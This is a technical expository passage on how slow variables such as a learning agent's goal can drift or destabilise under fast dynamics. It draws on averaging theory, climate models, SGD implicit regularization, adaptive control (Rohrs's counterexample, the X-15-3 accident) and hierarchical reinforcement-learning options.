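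According to the lecture notes *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems*, averaging gives no information about stability when solutions of the averaged equation circle an equilibrium without approaching it. The cycling predators and prey were an example of this.

The guarantee is weaker for learning agents whose fast variables approach a bounded set but don't necessarily settle at a point. For such systems, *Closeness of Solutions for Singularly Perturbed Systems via Averaging*, by Deghat, Ahmadizadeh and colleagues, proves an error of order √ε over a finite time. For ε = 0.001, that is about 0.03, compared with 0.001 for an error of order ε, ignoring constants.

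The other difficulty is that the classical theorem assumes the fast motion doesn't depend on the slow variable, but the dispatchers adapt their routes to the mission. *Large Deviations and Adiabatic Transitions for Dynamical Systems and Markov Processes* (Kifer, 2007) covers the case where each affects the other. The average of g may then jump as y changes, and the averaged equation may have several solutions or none. For certain chaotic fast motions, Kifer shows that the approximation still holds over times of order 1/ε, except for a small set of starting points whose size shrinks exponentially as 1/ε grows.

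### Random drift

If the dispatchers matched the mission exactly instead of overshooting, λ(y) would equal y and the reduced dynamics would be zero everywhere. Only noise would then move the mission, and nothing would pull it back to its original value.

Suppose each update adds b times a random error with mean 0 and variance 1. After n independent updates, the variance of y is nb², so its typical displacement is b√n. With b = 0.001, a million updates produce a typical displacement of 1, as large as the company's full 0-to-1 scale. A smaller b does help, because the number of updates needed to reach a given displacement grows as 1/b². At b = 0.0001, the same drift takes 100 million updates.

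Shrinking the steps makes the mission converge but doesn't make it stable. If b(n) = 1/n, the variances of the steps add up to about 1.64, so the mission eventually stops, typically about 1.3 from where it began. Borkar's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires reduced dynamics with one attracting equilibrium.

An anchor of strength 1 changes the update to y ← (1 − b)y + b × error. The variance then settles at b/(2 − b), where the anchor's pull balances the new noise. With b = 0.001, the typical displacement is about 0.022, however many updates follow. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, gives a more general formula, under which an anchor of strength 0.1 allows a displacement of about 0.071. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, successive errors tend to push the same way, and the mission's typical displacement rises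 to about 0.097 even with an anchor of strength 1.

Random drift can also hide systematic drift. Suppose each unanchored update has a bias of 0.01 in addition to its unit noise. After n updates, the bias has moved the mission in proportion to n and the noise in proportion to √n, so the two are equal only after 10,000 updates. With b = 0.001, the bias has by then moved the mission by 0.1. Someone who watched for a shorter time would have trouble distinguishing the bias from chance.

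### Hasselmann's climate model

The classic application of these ideas is to climate. *Stochastic climate models, Part I* (Hasselmann, 1976) divided the Earth system into fast weather, which changes over a few days, and slow components such as oceans, ice sheets and vegetation, which respond over months, years or longer. Climate modellers had usually replaced the weather with its average effect. The averaged equations were deterministic, and most of the simpler models settled into a steady state, so they had to attribute climate variability to outside causes such as changes in sunlight. Hasselmann kept the fluctuations that averaging removes and treated them as random forcing on the slow components.

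In this model the climate adds up the effects of the weather, and its typical distance from the starting state grows as the square root of time. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2021* compares the climate to a disoriented man with an untrained dog on a lead. The man moves slowly, and only because the dog tugs him in every direction.

Hasselmann estimated that, without stabilising feedback, weather alone would within about a century change the extent of the ice as much as an ice age does. Since the real climate is steadier, some feedback must stabilise it. Hasselmann therefore argued that researchers should look for the negative feedbacks that balance the constant disturbance, rather than for positive feedbacks to explain why climate varies. With linear negative feedback, the spread of climate states stops growing and their distribution becomes fixed.

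Frankignoul and Hasselmann (1977), in *Stochastic climate models, Part II*, applied the model to the upper ocean. They found that it could explain large, long-lasting anomalies in sea-surface temperature as the surface layers' response to short-lived atmospheric disturbances.

In some physical systems, the source of the noise also supplies the resistance. Water molecules that strike a floating grain of dust, for example, both jostle it and slow it down. *A fusion of concepts* (2026) points out that Hasselmann's climate model has no such link, since the feedbacks that stabilise climate are separate from the weather that disturbs it. A learning agent's goal is more like the climate than the dust grain. Noise in the agent's experience supplies no restoring force, so a designer has to add one or show that the update rule already contains it.

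With Hasselmann's approach, short records of the fast variable are enough to predict the spread of the slow one. A few weeks of atmospheric data can determine how fast the spread of sea temperature anomalies grows over several months. In the same way, the company could measure the noise in its daily figures for a few weeks and estimate how far an unanchored mission would wander in a year, as long as the noise kept the same statistics.

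A chaotic fast system can drive a slow variable as random noise would, even if the fast system is fully deterministic. Kelly and Melbourne (2014) give conditions for this in *Deterministic homogenization for fast-slow systems with chaotic noise*. Their proof covers the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, and assumes that the slow variable doesn't influence the fast one. *Homogenization of Fully-Coupled Chaotic Fast-Slow Systems via Intermediate Stochastic Regularization* (2020) notes that there are far fewer results for systems with influence in both directions. It derives a random slow equation for such systems by adding a little noise and then letting it vanish.

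Even an anchored variable can eventually escape if the reduced dynamics have a second attracting equilibrium. Kifer shows that over times exponential in 1/ε, rare runs of fast fluctuations carry the slow variable from near one equilibrium to near another. If the typical wait is e^(c/ε) with c = 0.01, halving the speed ratio ε from 0.001 to 0.0005 squares the wait, from about 22,000 time units to about 485 million. Slowing a goal's changes therefore protects it much more if it is anchored. For an unanchored goal, halving the step size only quadruples the time noise takes to produce a given drift.

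### Steady drift in trained networks

In neural network training, fast noise can move a slow variable in a consistent direction. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors on the training data. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly estimates the downhill direction from a few examples and takes a step of size η, the learning rate. A large network can often fit its training data perfectly with many parameter settings, which form a connected surface like the floor of a valley. The loss pulls the parameters back if they move up the valley's walls but does not affect movement along the floor.

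Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied how networks keep changing after they fit their training data when each training step adds a fresh random error to the correct answer. They trained small networks to draw a curve through points on a graph. Without noise, a network stopped changing once it fitted the points, with a curve about 5.2 units long. With noise, the network first reached almost zero error and then, over a much longer time, shortened its curve to about 4.3 units while still fitting the points. In another experiment, they trained a model to reconstruct a large table of numbers from partial measurements. Training without noise left a large error on new measurements, while training with noise gradually removed it.

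A simple valley shows why noise that averages zero can cause steady drift. Let x be the distance from the floor, y the position along it and a(y) the steepness of the walls at y, so that the loss is ½a(y)x². The slope in the y direction is ½a′(y)x², where a′(y) is the rate at which the walls steepen. Because x² is positive on both sides of the floor, displacement to either side pushes y towards gentler walls, so the pushes don't cancel. With suitably scaled noisy answers of the kind Blanc and colleagues used, x² averages about η/2, so each step moves y by about −η²a′(y)/4. For a step size of η = 0.001 and a′ = 1, y drifts about 1 unit in 4 million steps.

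Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, proved the corresponding result for general valleys and many kinds of noise. Fluctuations across the valley settle into a steady pattern after about 1/η steps, but the parameters need about 1/η² steps to travel a substantial distance along it. Motion along the valley is therefore about 1/η times slower, even though every parameter has the same learning rate. The analysis by Blanc and colleagues was valid for only about 1/η^1.6 steps, or 63,000 when η is 0.001, which is too few for much movement. Li and colleagues extended it to 1/η² steps, or a million, and derived an equation for the path. They say that such a small velocity accumulates because no force pushes back along the valley floor.

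Later work shows that the direction of the drift depends on the training method. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) analyses Adam, a method that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. When the training answers are noisy, ordinary stochastic gradient descent drifts towards a smaller sum of the loss's curvatures along the parameter axes, whereas Adam drifts towards a smaller sum of their square roots. Adam needed less data to recover a solution with few non-zero entries, but had no such advantage in a problem that required a different kind of simplicity. The paper also cites a 2023 result that adding momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, doesn't change the drift of ordinary gradient descent.

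None of these experiments measured an agent's goals, and the drift often improved the networks. But the experiments do show that good performance throughout training is weak evidence of a stable goal. If two objectives lead to the same behaviour on the training data, the loss is the same for both, and noise in training could move the parameters steadily from one towards the other.

### The cost of slowness

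These dangers might suggest making the goal as slow as possible. But sometimes the right goal changes, and then a slow goal falls behind. Suppose that the mission ought to follow customers' needs, which move at speed v per update. The managers see these needs with noise of variance σ² and close a fraction b of the apparent gap each time. To keep pace, the mission must move by v per update, so the gap settles at v/b. The noise adds a variance of about bσ²/2 when b is small. The expected squared error is therefore

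v²/b² + bσ²/2,

which is smallest when b = (4v²/σ²)^(1/3). For v = 0.0001 and σ = 1, the best value is about 0.0034:

| Update rate b | Lag | Typical error from noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.007 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.10 |
| 0.0034 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.051 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

A rate of 0.001 makes the mission steadier than the best rate does, but doubles its total error.

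In *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021) give the same cube-root law, with a different constant, for a broad class of learning problems with moving targets. They note that no choice of rate makes the combined error from noise and movement arbitrarily small. When the target moves slowly relative to the noise, they recommend starting with a larger rate and reducing it in stages to the best one, which removes the initial error sooner. The reduction has to stop there because an algorithm whose step sizes decay to zero, as in Borkar's theorem, eventually stops updating and can no longer follow a moving target (*Asynchronous adaptive networks*, 2015).

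A more sophisticated rule can't avoid this tradeoff. For a one-dimensional target with bell-curve noise, Khodadadian proves that, over a specified range of target movement, a well-chosen constant rate comes within a constant factor of the smallest worst-case error any method could achieve, even one that uses future observations. Choosing that rate requires knowing how noisy the observations are and how much the target moves. Khodadadian's alternative is to combine several trackers running at different rates, but this needs extra, unbiased observations of the target itself. For an agent's goal, that would mean a separate source of evidence about what the goal should be.

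The best rate is zero only when the target never moves (v = 0). Even then, a frozen goal keeps any error it started with.

Anchoring has a similar drawback. If the managers pull the mission towards customers' needs θ with strength 1 and towards the original charter, at 0, with strength k, the mission settles at θ/(1 + k). With k = 2, when customers' needs change, the mission changes by only a third as much. The anchor resists this change as strongly as it resists drift, because its pull depends only on how far the mission has moved from the charter.

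## When do fast dynamics destabilise a slow variable?

In the examples of drift so far, the reduced dynamics predicted the mission's path correctly. Such predictions are reliable only if the fast variable has an equilibrium it can keep following as the slow variable moves. That equilibrium may disappear, move away too quickly, or depend on parts of the system that the designer's model leaves out. In each case the slow variable can become unstable, however small the speed ratio is.

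### A fast equilibrium that disappears

Suppose that the delivery company's routes reinforce themselves, because drivers and customers get used to whatever the vans are doing:

dx/dt = y + x − x³

dy/dt = −εx

Here x and y are again the deviations of the routes and the mission, and positive values mean more weight on express runs. The term x is the reinforcement, and −x³ limits it. The managers counteract current practice, so if there are too many express runs, they shift the mission towards remote villages.

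The routes stop changing when y = x³ − x. For y between about −0.385 and 0.385, this equation has three solutions. Two are stable habits, one with few express runs and one with many, and the third is an unstable point between them. Outside that range, the equation has only one solution. Borkar's theorem requires a single fast equilibrium for each y, so it doesn't apply here.

If the company starts with few express runs, x is negative and the managers raise y. The routes follow the lower habit until y reaches about 0.385 and x about −0.58. At this point, called a fold, the stable equilibrium merges with the unstable one and both vanish. The only equilibrium left is at x ≈ 1.15, so the routes jump there. Now x is positive, so the managers lower y. The routes keep the upper habit past 0.385, until y reaches −0.385. They then jump to x ≈ −1.15, and the cycle starts again.

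This is a relaxation oscillation, in which long periods of slow change alternate with sudden jumps. One cycle takes about 1.6/ε days plus the time taken by the jumps, or roughly 1,700 days when ε is 0.001. A smaller ε makes the cycle longer but leaves its width almost unchanged. The system's only resting point is x = y = 0, where the coefficient matrix has rows (1, 1) and (−ε, 0). The matrix's trace is 1, so the point is unstable at every speed ratio.

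The mission still stays within about 0.385 of its original value, because beyond that range the managers always push it back. Borkar's differential inclusion gives the same range. Within that range, mixtures of the two habits would allow the mission to rise, fall or stay constant, so the inclusion alone doesn't imply the cycle.

An anchor can stop the cycle without bringing the mission back to its reference value. Adding an anchor term changes the managers' rule to dy/dt = ε(−x − ky), and the cycling stops once k exceeds 1.5. With k = 2, the routes settle at 0.71 and the mission at −0.35, or at those values with the signs reversed, depending on which habit the dispatchers had. With k = 10, the mission stays within 0.1 of its reference value, but the routes are stuck at an extreme, either 0.95 or −0.95.

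Small disturbances to the routes die away more slowly as a fold approaches, which gives some warning of a jump. Their decay rate is 3x² − 1, which falls from 3 just after one jump to zero at the next fold. Dispatchers could expect a jump if they noticed the routes taking longer and longer to recover from a bad day.

### An environment that moves too quickly

A fast variable can also fail to follow an equilibrium that still exists but moves too fast. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, call this rate-induced tipping. They distinguish it from tipping caused by noise and from tipping at a fold or another point where an equilibrium loses stability.

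Their simplest model has a tipping radius R, the distance from equilibrium beyond which the variable no longer returns. If the routes close the gap to customers' demand at rate m, and demand moves at a steady speed r, the gap settles at r/m, as the mission's lag did in the earlier example of customers' changing needs. But here the routes stop following demand if r/m exceeds R. The critical speed is therefore mR, which is 0.5 per day if, for example, m = 1 per day and R = 0.5.

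Estimating this limit from how quickly the system recovers from small disturbances can give too high a value. Suppose the routes' deviation from demand, z, follows dz/dt = z² − 1 + r, where r is the speed at which demand moves. When demand stands still, z rests at −1 and grows without bound if it rises above 1. Small deviations from −1 shrink at rate 2, and the distance to the threshold is also 2, so the simple model predicts a critical speed of 2 × 2 = 4. But when demand moves, the resting point and the threshold are at −√(1 − r) and √(1 − r), and they meet at r = 1. The actual critical speed is therefore 1, a quarter of the estimate, because the pull towards equilibrium is weaker far from the resting point than the simple model assumes.

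Ashwin and colleagues found the same effect in a simple model of the Earth's temperature. In two runs, they smoothly changed the parameters that describe how ice reflects sunlight, using the same starting and final values each time. Both sets of values allow a stable climate. The temperature returned to its equilibrium when the rate constant was 0.18 per year, but ran away at 0.19 per year.

Making the goal slower doesn't prevent this kind of failure and can make it more likely. One of their examples has a fast and a slow variable as well as a moving environment. In the report's notation, its simplest version is

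dx/dt = y − x(1 − x)

dy/dt = ε(r − x)

Let y be the gap between customers' needs and the mission, and let x be the dispatchers' use of unusual routes. Customers' needs change at speed εr, which widens the gap. As it widens, dispatchers try more unusual routes, and managers learn from those routes and close the gap. The fast equilibrium is stable only while x is below 1/2, and it disappears at a fold when y reaches 1/4. If r is 0.4, x settles at 0.4 and y at 0.24. If r is 0.6, y is still growing when x reaches 1/2, so y passes 1/4 and x moves away from its former equilibrium.

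The critical speed of the environment is therefore ε/2. At ε = 0.001, the agent can tolerate needs that change by up to 0.0005 a day. If its goal changed ten times more slowly, it could tolerate only a tenth of that. With a steeper version of the managers' rule, the system returns to the same equilibrium from every starting point when the environment is constant, but it tips when the environment changes too fast. Ashwin and colleagues conclude that the system is sure to keep up only if the environment changes much more slowly than the slow variable, which requires three timescales rather than two.

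The usual warning signs may not appear before rate-induced tipping, because the equilibrium never loses stability. In the simplest cases, where the environment moves at a constant speed, similar methods may still give warning. Faster change can also prevent tipping, since a system that would tip if its environment crossed a danger zone slowly may escape if the crossing is quick enough.

### Slow parameters and fast measurements

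Engineers have studied these failures most closely in adaptive control. A controller measures the output of a machine, called the plant, and chooses the plant's input. An adaptive controller also adjusts its own parameters, such as how strongly it reacts to an error, while the plant is running. The plant's state is the fast variable, and the parameters are usually the slow one. A change in the parameters is not goal drift, because the top-level objective, to follow commands, stays fixed. But the same problems could affect a learned goal, because it would also be a slow quantity that a system adjusts from its own fast measurements.

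In a simple example, a controller has to hold x at zero against a constant push d, and K is the strength of its feedback:

dx/dt = −Kx + d

dK/dt = εx²

The controller increases its feedback gain K at a rate set by x², so K grows whenever x is not zero. If nothing disturbs the system, x decays to zero and K stops growing. But a constant disturbance d makes x settle at d/K, which is never quite zero, so K grows forever. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) attributes this growth, called parameter drift, to windup, in which a controller keeps accumulating an error that a disturbance prevents it from removing.

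Replacing x with d/K gives dK/dt = εd²/K², so K³ increases by 3εd² per unit of time. With ε = 0.001 and d = 1, K takes about 333,000 time units to rise from 1 to 10. Halving ε doubles this time and halving d quadruples it, but neither stops the drift. Meanwhile the error x falls from 1 to 0.1, so the controller performs better as K drifts. A large K does no harm in this idealised plant, but real plants tolerate only a limited amount of feedback.

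### Rohrs's counterexample

In the late 1970s, engineers proved that several adaptive controllers would keep a plant stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between its input and output. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) objected in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that designers never know the relative degree of a physical plant, because every model leaves out some fast dynamics.

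They simulated a plant that seemed very simple. According to the designer's model, its output v responds to the input u by dv/dt = −v + 2u. With feedback u = −Kv, deviations shrink at rate 1 + 2K, so the model allows feedback of any strength. But the simulated plant also had two fast modes that die away at rate 15, and with these modes the loop is stable only if K is below about 17. The controller started at K = 0.65, and Rohrs and colleagues gave it several combinations of command and disturbance:

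| Command | Disturbance in the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, but K drifts until the loop is unstable |
| 0 | constant 3 | output settles for a long time, but K drifts until the loop is unstable |

Two mechanisms explain the failures. At 16.1 radians per second, the controlled plant responds half a cycle late, so a correction that should reduce the swing enlarges it. As the adaptation keeps amplifying the swing, the loop becomes unstable. At 8 radians per second, the lag is smaller and the swing doesn't reinforce itself. But a persistent disturbance still leaves an error, and the adaptation rule multiplies this error by a measured signal that contains the same disturbance. The product doesn't average to zero, so K drifts as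 it did in the simple example.

Rohrs and colleagues stress that a smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance makes the failure take four times as long. Filtering high frequencies out of the plant's output leaves the problem unchanged, and filtering them out of the error only lowers the frequency that causes it. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence in practice.

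An earlier result, which the 1983 paper cites, showed that adaptive controllers could remain stable under timescale separation, with the omitted modes much faster than the modelled part of the plant, but only if they started close enough to equilibrium. Slow adaptation can also be unstable, and the instability appears as a drift. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described this as a new phenomenon that doesn't occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

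### Åström's reply

The control theorist Karl Johan Åström responded within months with *Analysis of Rohrs Counterexamples to Adaptive Control* (1983). His *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) traced the trouble to disturbances interacting with unmodelled dynamics. It argued that persistency of excitation plays a major role, and presented ways to avoid the difficulties. An input is persistently exciting if it varies enough, for long enough, to reveal the right parameter values.

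Rohrs's constant commands don't vary enough to determine both of the controller's parameters, the feedback strength K and a gain F on the command c. The controller's input to the plant is u = Fc − Kv, so the output at rest is v = 2Fc/(1 + 2K), which equals the command whenever F = K + 1/2. Both K = 1 with F = 1.5 and K = 20 with F = 20.5 satisfy this, but the real loop is unstable for the second pair. Only K = 1 gives the response speed the designers wanted, but a constant command carries no information about speed. Adapting to the data therefore doesn't correct drift along the line F = K + 1/2, just as training doesn't correct a network's drift along the floor of a valley in its loss.

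Adding a slow oscillation to the command would make the points on the line perform differently and pull the parameters towards K = 1. The inputs also have to be informative at frequencies where the designer's model is accurate. The command 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t varies enough to determine two parameters, but much of its information comes from a frequency at which the model is badly wrong.

Åström's diagnosis seems right, and it narrows Rohrs's conclusion without overturning it. An adaptive controller of the original kind will still fail if it follows a constant command for long enough under a small, steady disturbance. In 1985, the year of his *A Commentary on the C.E. Rohrs et al. Paper*, Åström also wrote *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* with Rohrs and Stein, who had both co-written the original paper. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson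 (2005) described the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. He counted it among several failures that engineers need to explain and remedy before they can trust the technology.

### Bursting

Some adaptive systems repeatedly fail and recover. Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that, under several widely used algorithms, a system's variables can suddenly swing widely and then settle. He attributed these bursts to a lack of informative inputs.

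In a quiet period the commands hardly change and the output looks good. The data therefore contain little information about the parameters, which drift because of noise. Eventually the parameters reach values that make the loop unstable, and the output starts to swing. The swings are informative, so the controller quickly learns better parameters and the output settles. The data then become uninformative again, and the parameters resume drifting.

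The quiet period can be very long. If noise moved K in Rohrs's plant by 0.01 in a random direction at each update, K would typically take about 2.7 million updates to wander from 0.65 to 17. Someone watching only the output during this time would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Lack of informative inputs may not be the only cause of bursting. Espana and Praly (1993) qualified Anderson's explanation and studied bursts as part of the system's wider dynamics, which can include chaos. Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* treats deterministic mechanisms separately from those that depend on noise.

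### The X-15-3 accident

The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller happened on 15 November 1967 to X-15-3, a rocket-powered research aircraft. It was the only one of the three X-15s with the MH-96, an adaptive controller made by Honeywell. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the aircraft entered uncontrolled flight at 230,000 feet and close to five times the speed of sound, and later broke up. The pilot, Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the first and only fatal flight accident on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

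The MH-96 flight controller compared the aircraft's rotation with the rotation the pilot wanted and multiplied the difference by an adjustable gain. A high gain made the aircraft respond well, but too high a gain made it oscillate. The controller monitored its own output for oscillations of around half a cycle per second, the frequency at which the designers expected instability to appear. It lowered the gain when the signal at that frequency exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise. This kept the gain close to the value at which the aircraft would begin to oscillate throughout the flight.

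The rule couldn't distinguish oscillation caused by too much gain from other motion at similar frequencies. The adaptive systems NASA tested in flight were also only experimental or prototype versions, and according to Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, nobody seriously tried to optimise their performance. Even so, the MH-96 usually worked well. Pilots generally rated X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains, especially during re-entry, when flying conditions changed fastest.

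Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, asked how the controller and the aircraft's dynamics together might have caused the crash, and whether a modern controller could have prevented it. Their 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describes an earlier version of the reconstruction. They had no flight recordings, so they worked from an account based on the radio transcript. The sequence began with an electrical disturbance, which they modelled as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface 80 seconds into the simulation.

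The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, as the real one had, and later fell into a spinning dive. The adaptive gain system then went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and could not bring the nose up. The simulation differed from the real flight in some respects. For example, the simulated aircraft never came out of the spin, whereas Adams recovered from his before the limit cycle began. The oscillation then prevented any further recovery, and Adams's aircraft broke up.

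Dydek and colleagues then simulated the same failure using a controller that had a proof of stability instead of the MH-96. The aircraft stayed under control and completed its manoeuvre. The simulation tested only one assumed failure, so it doesn't support their conclusion that all the X-15 flights would have ended safely with such controllers. Unlike the MH-96, the new controller kept its parameters within a limit, but it also measured more of the aircraft's motion, allowed for the limited range of the control surfaces and had a well-designed fixed controller underneath. The result doesn't show which of these differences kept the aircraft under control.

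NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* says that an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment started the accident and that the control system contributed to it. The MH-96 was also designed to change its gains rapidly, so the case is not a clean test of timescale separation. It is better evidence about unmodelled changes, because a rule that had worked on many flights failed when the aircraft no longer behaved as the designers had assumed. The adaptive controller planned for NASA's Space Launch System rocket nevertheless borrows concepts from the X-15's.

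### Leakage, dead zones and projection

Engineers have several ways to prevent parameter drift. Leakage anchors the parameter by pulling it toward a fixed value. A dead zone switches adaptation off whenever the error is below a threshold. Projection blocks any update that would move the parameter outside a predefined safe set.

The simple controller with feedback strength K shows how they differ. Suppose the designers want to stop K at about 5 when the push d is 1. They can use leakage towards K = 1, which changes the rule to dK/dt = ε[x² − 0.01(K − 1)]. Alternatively, they can ignore errors below 0.2, or they can forbid K from exceeding 5. If the push later turns out to be 3, the three remedies give different results:

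| Remedy | Final K, d = 1 | Final error, d = 1 | Final K, d = 3 | Final error, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | grows without limit | tends to 0 | grows without limit | tends to 0 |
| Leakage | 5 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Dead zone | 5 | 0.2 | 15 | 0.2 |
| Projection | 5 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.6 |

Leakage and the dead zone both keep K finite, but its final value depends on the size of the disturbance. If the real plant became unstable at K = 8, a disturbance of 3 would destabilise it with either method. Projection keeps K at 5 in either case, but the error is larger.

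Leakage has another drawback, even without a disturbance. Suppose d is zero but the plant is unstable unless K is above 3, so dx/dt = (3 − K)x. Without leakage, K would grow past 3 and level off, and x would decay to zero. With leakage, K sinks back towards 1 whenever x is small. Once K falls below 3, x grows again and pushes K back up. The system can go through a long series of these bursts before it settles, with x at about 0.14 rather than zero. Researchers have studied this kind of bursting under leakage.

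A dead zone prevents drift completely if the designer knows how large an error the disturbance can cause, and it doesn't pull the parameter toward any particular value. But the controller never corrects errors below the threshold, even when wrong parameters cause them. If the threshold is too low, drift continues, and if it is too high, the controller learns very little.

Projection gives the strongest guarantee about the parameter itself, because no fast signal can push it out of the safe set. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that projection keeps the whole system bounded under any command, for a class of plants that includes Rohrs's. Most earlier answers to Rohrs were qualitative or valid only near equilibrium, and many required persistently exciting commands. Dydek and colleagues used a softer version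 for the X-15 that lets the parameters adapt freely up to a limit and applies a restoring term only beyond it.

Projection keeps a slow goal within the set for every path the fast variable might take, so it meets the definition of stability with a tolerance δ. But someone has to know in advance which values are safe, because a set that is too large includes harmful values and one that is too small may exclude the right one. The goal can still drift within the set, and a steady disturbance will often hold it at the edge.

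Informative inputs address the cause of the drift by making wrong parameters produce visible errors. A small disturbance then typically shifts the parameters a little instead of moving them without limit. However, someone has to disturb the system deliberately. A delivery company would have to run trial routes it expects to be worse, and a pilot would have to accept extra motion. For a learned goal, an informative input would be a situation where two candidate goals require different actions, together with reliable evidence about which action is right.

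Unmodelled dynamics limit all these guarantees. *A Historical Perspective* says that robustness to them is considerably harder to achieve than robustness to bounded disturbances or changing parameters. According to *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019), the guarantees no longer hold from every starting point once the analysis includes unmodelled dynamics. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) says that a general solution from 1988 ensured only negligible robustness, because its bounds grew so fast with the uncertainty about the plant.

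Recent work on controllers that use neural networks to model the plant faces the same difficulty. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability when the model's error, relative to the size of the plant's recent inputs and outputs, is below a threshold δ₀. A larger network can reduce the error, but it can also lower δ₀ by making the model more sensitive to its inputs and parameters, so a more accurate model can leave the controller with a smaller margin of safety.

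## How do hierarchical agents hold a goal while their actions change?

An adaptive controller changes its own parameters while its task of following commands stays the same. Similarly, hierarchical agents keep a subgoal while their actions change. For example, a head dispatcher may decide at eight o'clock to clear the northern depot by noon. During the morning, the dispatcher may reroute vans around a closed bridge and call in a spare driver, but the subgoal is still to clear the depot by noon.

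*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes several benefits of this arrangement. An agent that commits to one course for a while can explore more widely than one that chooses each action separately. It can trace a result back to a few large decisions instead of thousands of small ones, and it can reuse a skill in a new task. People may also find its behaviour easier to follow. But these benefits depend on how well the hierarchy suits the problem, and a poorly suited one can slow learning.

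### Options

Much of this research describes extended behaviour in terms of options. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option by three parts. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.)

- The start set contains the states in which the agent may begin the option.
- The internal policy chooses the actions while the option runs.
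- The stopping probability β(s) is the chance that the option ends when the agent arrives in state s.

An option for opening a door, for instance, can start only where there is a door. Its internal policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. A single action also counts as an option, one that always stops after one step.

If β is 0.05 in every state, the option lasts 1/0.05 = 20 steps on average, but about half of runs end within 14 steps and about 5% last more than 60. Usually β depends on the state, so the option continues until something relevant happens. An option that should give up after a fixed time also has to track how long it has been running, because the current state doesn't contain that information.

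An agent has to remember which option it is running. Sutton and colleagues point out that an option for picking up an object and an option for putting it down may require different actions in the same state. So when a robot's hand is halfway to the table, its next action depends on which option it is running, not just on the hand's position. The agent holds its subgoal by remembering the current option.

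To choose between options, the agent needs to know what each is worth. Suppose that option o starts in state s and ends n steps later in state s′. If the agent chooses as well as it can from then on, the option's value is

Q(s, o) = E[r + γⁿ max Q(s′, o′)]

Here r is the discounted reward the agent collects while the option runs, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the options o′ available in s′. E is the average over possible outcomes, including how long the option takes. The factor γⁿ penalises slow options by shrinking the value of whatever comes after them.

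### A house with four rooms

Sutton and colleagues illustrate options with a house of four rooms, divided into cells and joined by doorways. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. A move succeeds with probability 2/3, and otherwise the agent goes in one of the other three directions. Each room has two options, one for each of its doorways, and an option ends when the agent reaches its doorway. The only reward is 1 at the goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

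If we ignore failed moves, a cell n steps from the goal is worth 0.9ⁿ. Suppose that the agent is 6 steps from the east doorway and 4 steps from the south doorway. The goal is another doorway, 5 steps beyond the east one and 9 steps beyond the south one. The two options then have these values:

| Option | Steps to the doorway | Value at the doorway | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the east doorway | 6 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | 0.9⁶ × 0.59 ≈ 0.31 |
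| Go to the south doorway | 4 | 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 | 0.9⁴ × 0.39 ≈ 0.25 |

The agent should go east, although the south doorway is nearer. It reaches the goal in 11 moves but chooses between options only twice.

Options also make planning faster. One standard planning method starts from the goal and repeatedly updates the value of every cell. Accurate values spread by one cell per pass with single moves, but by a whole room with the doorway options. After two passes with the options, every cell in the house had an accurate value, giving the agent an optimal route from anywhere.

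The doorway options did less well when Sutton and colleagues put the goal in the middle of a room. An agent that could only walk between doorways never aimed at the goal and reached it only by chance. Restoring its single-step moves solved the problem. Even perfectly stable subgoals can therefore prevent an agent from achieving its top-level objective. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot whose fixed door-opening skill may fail on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle.

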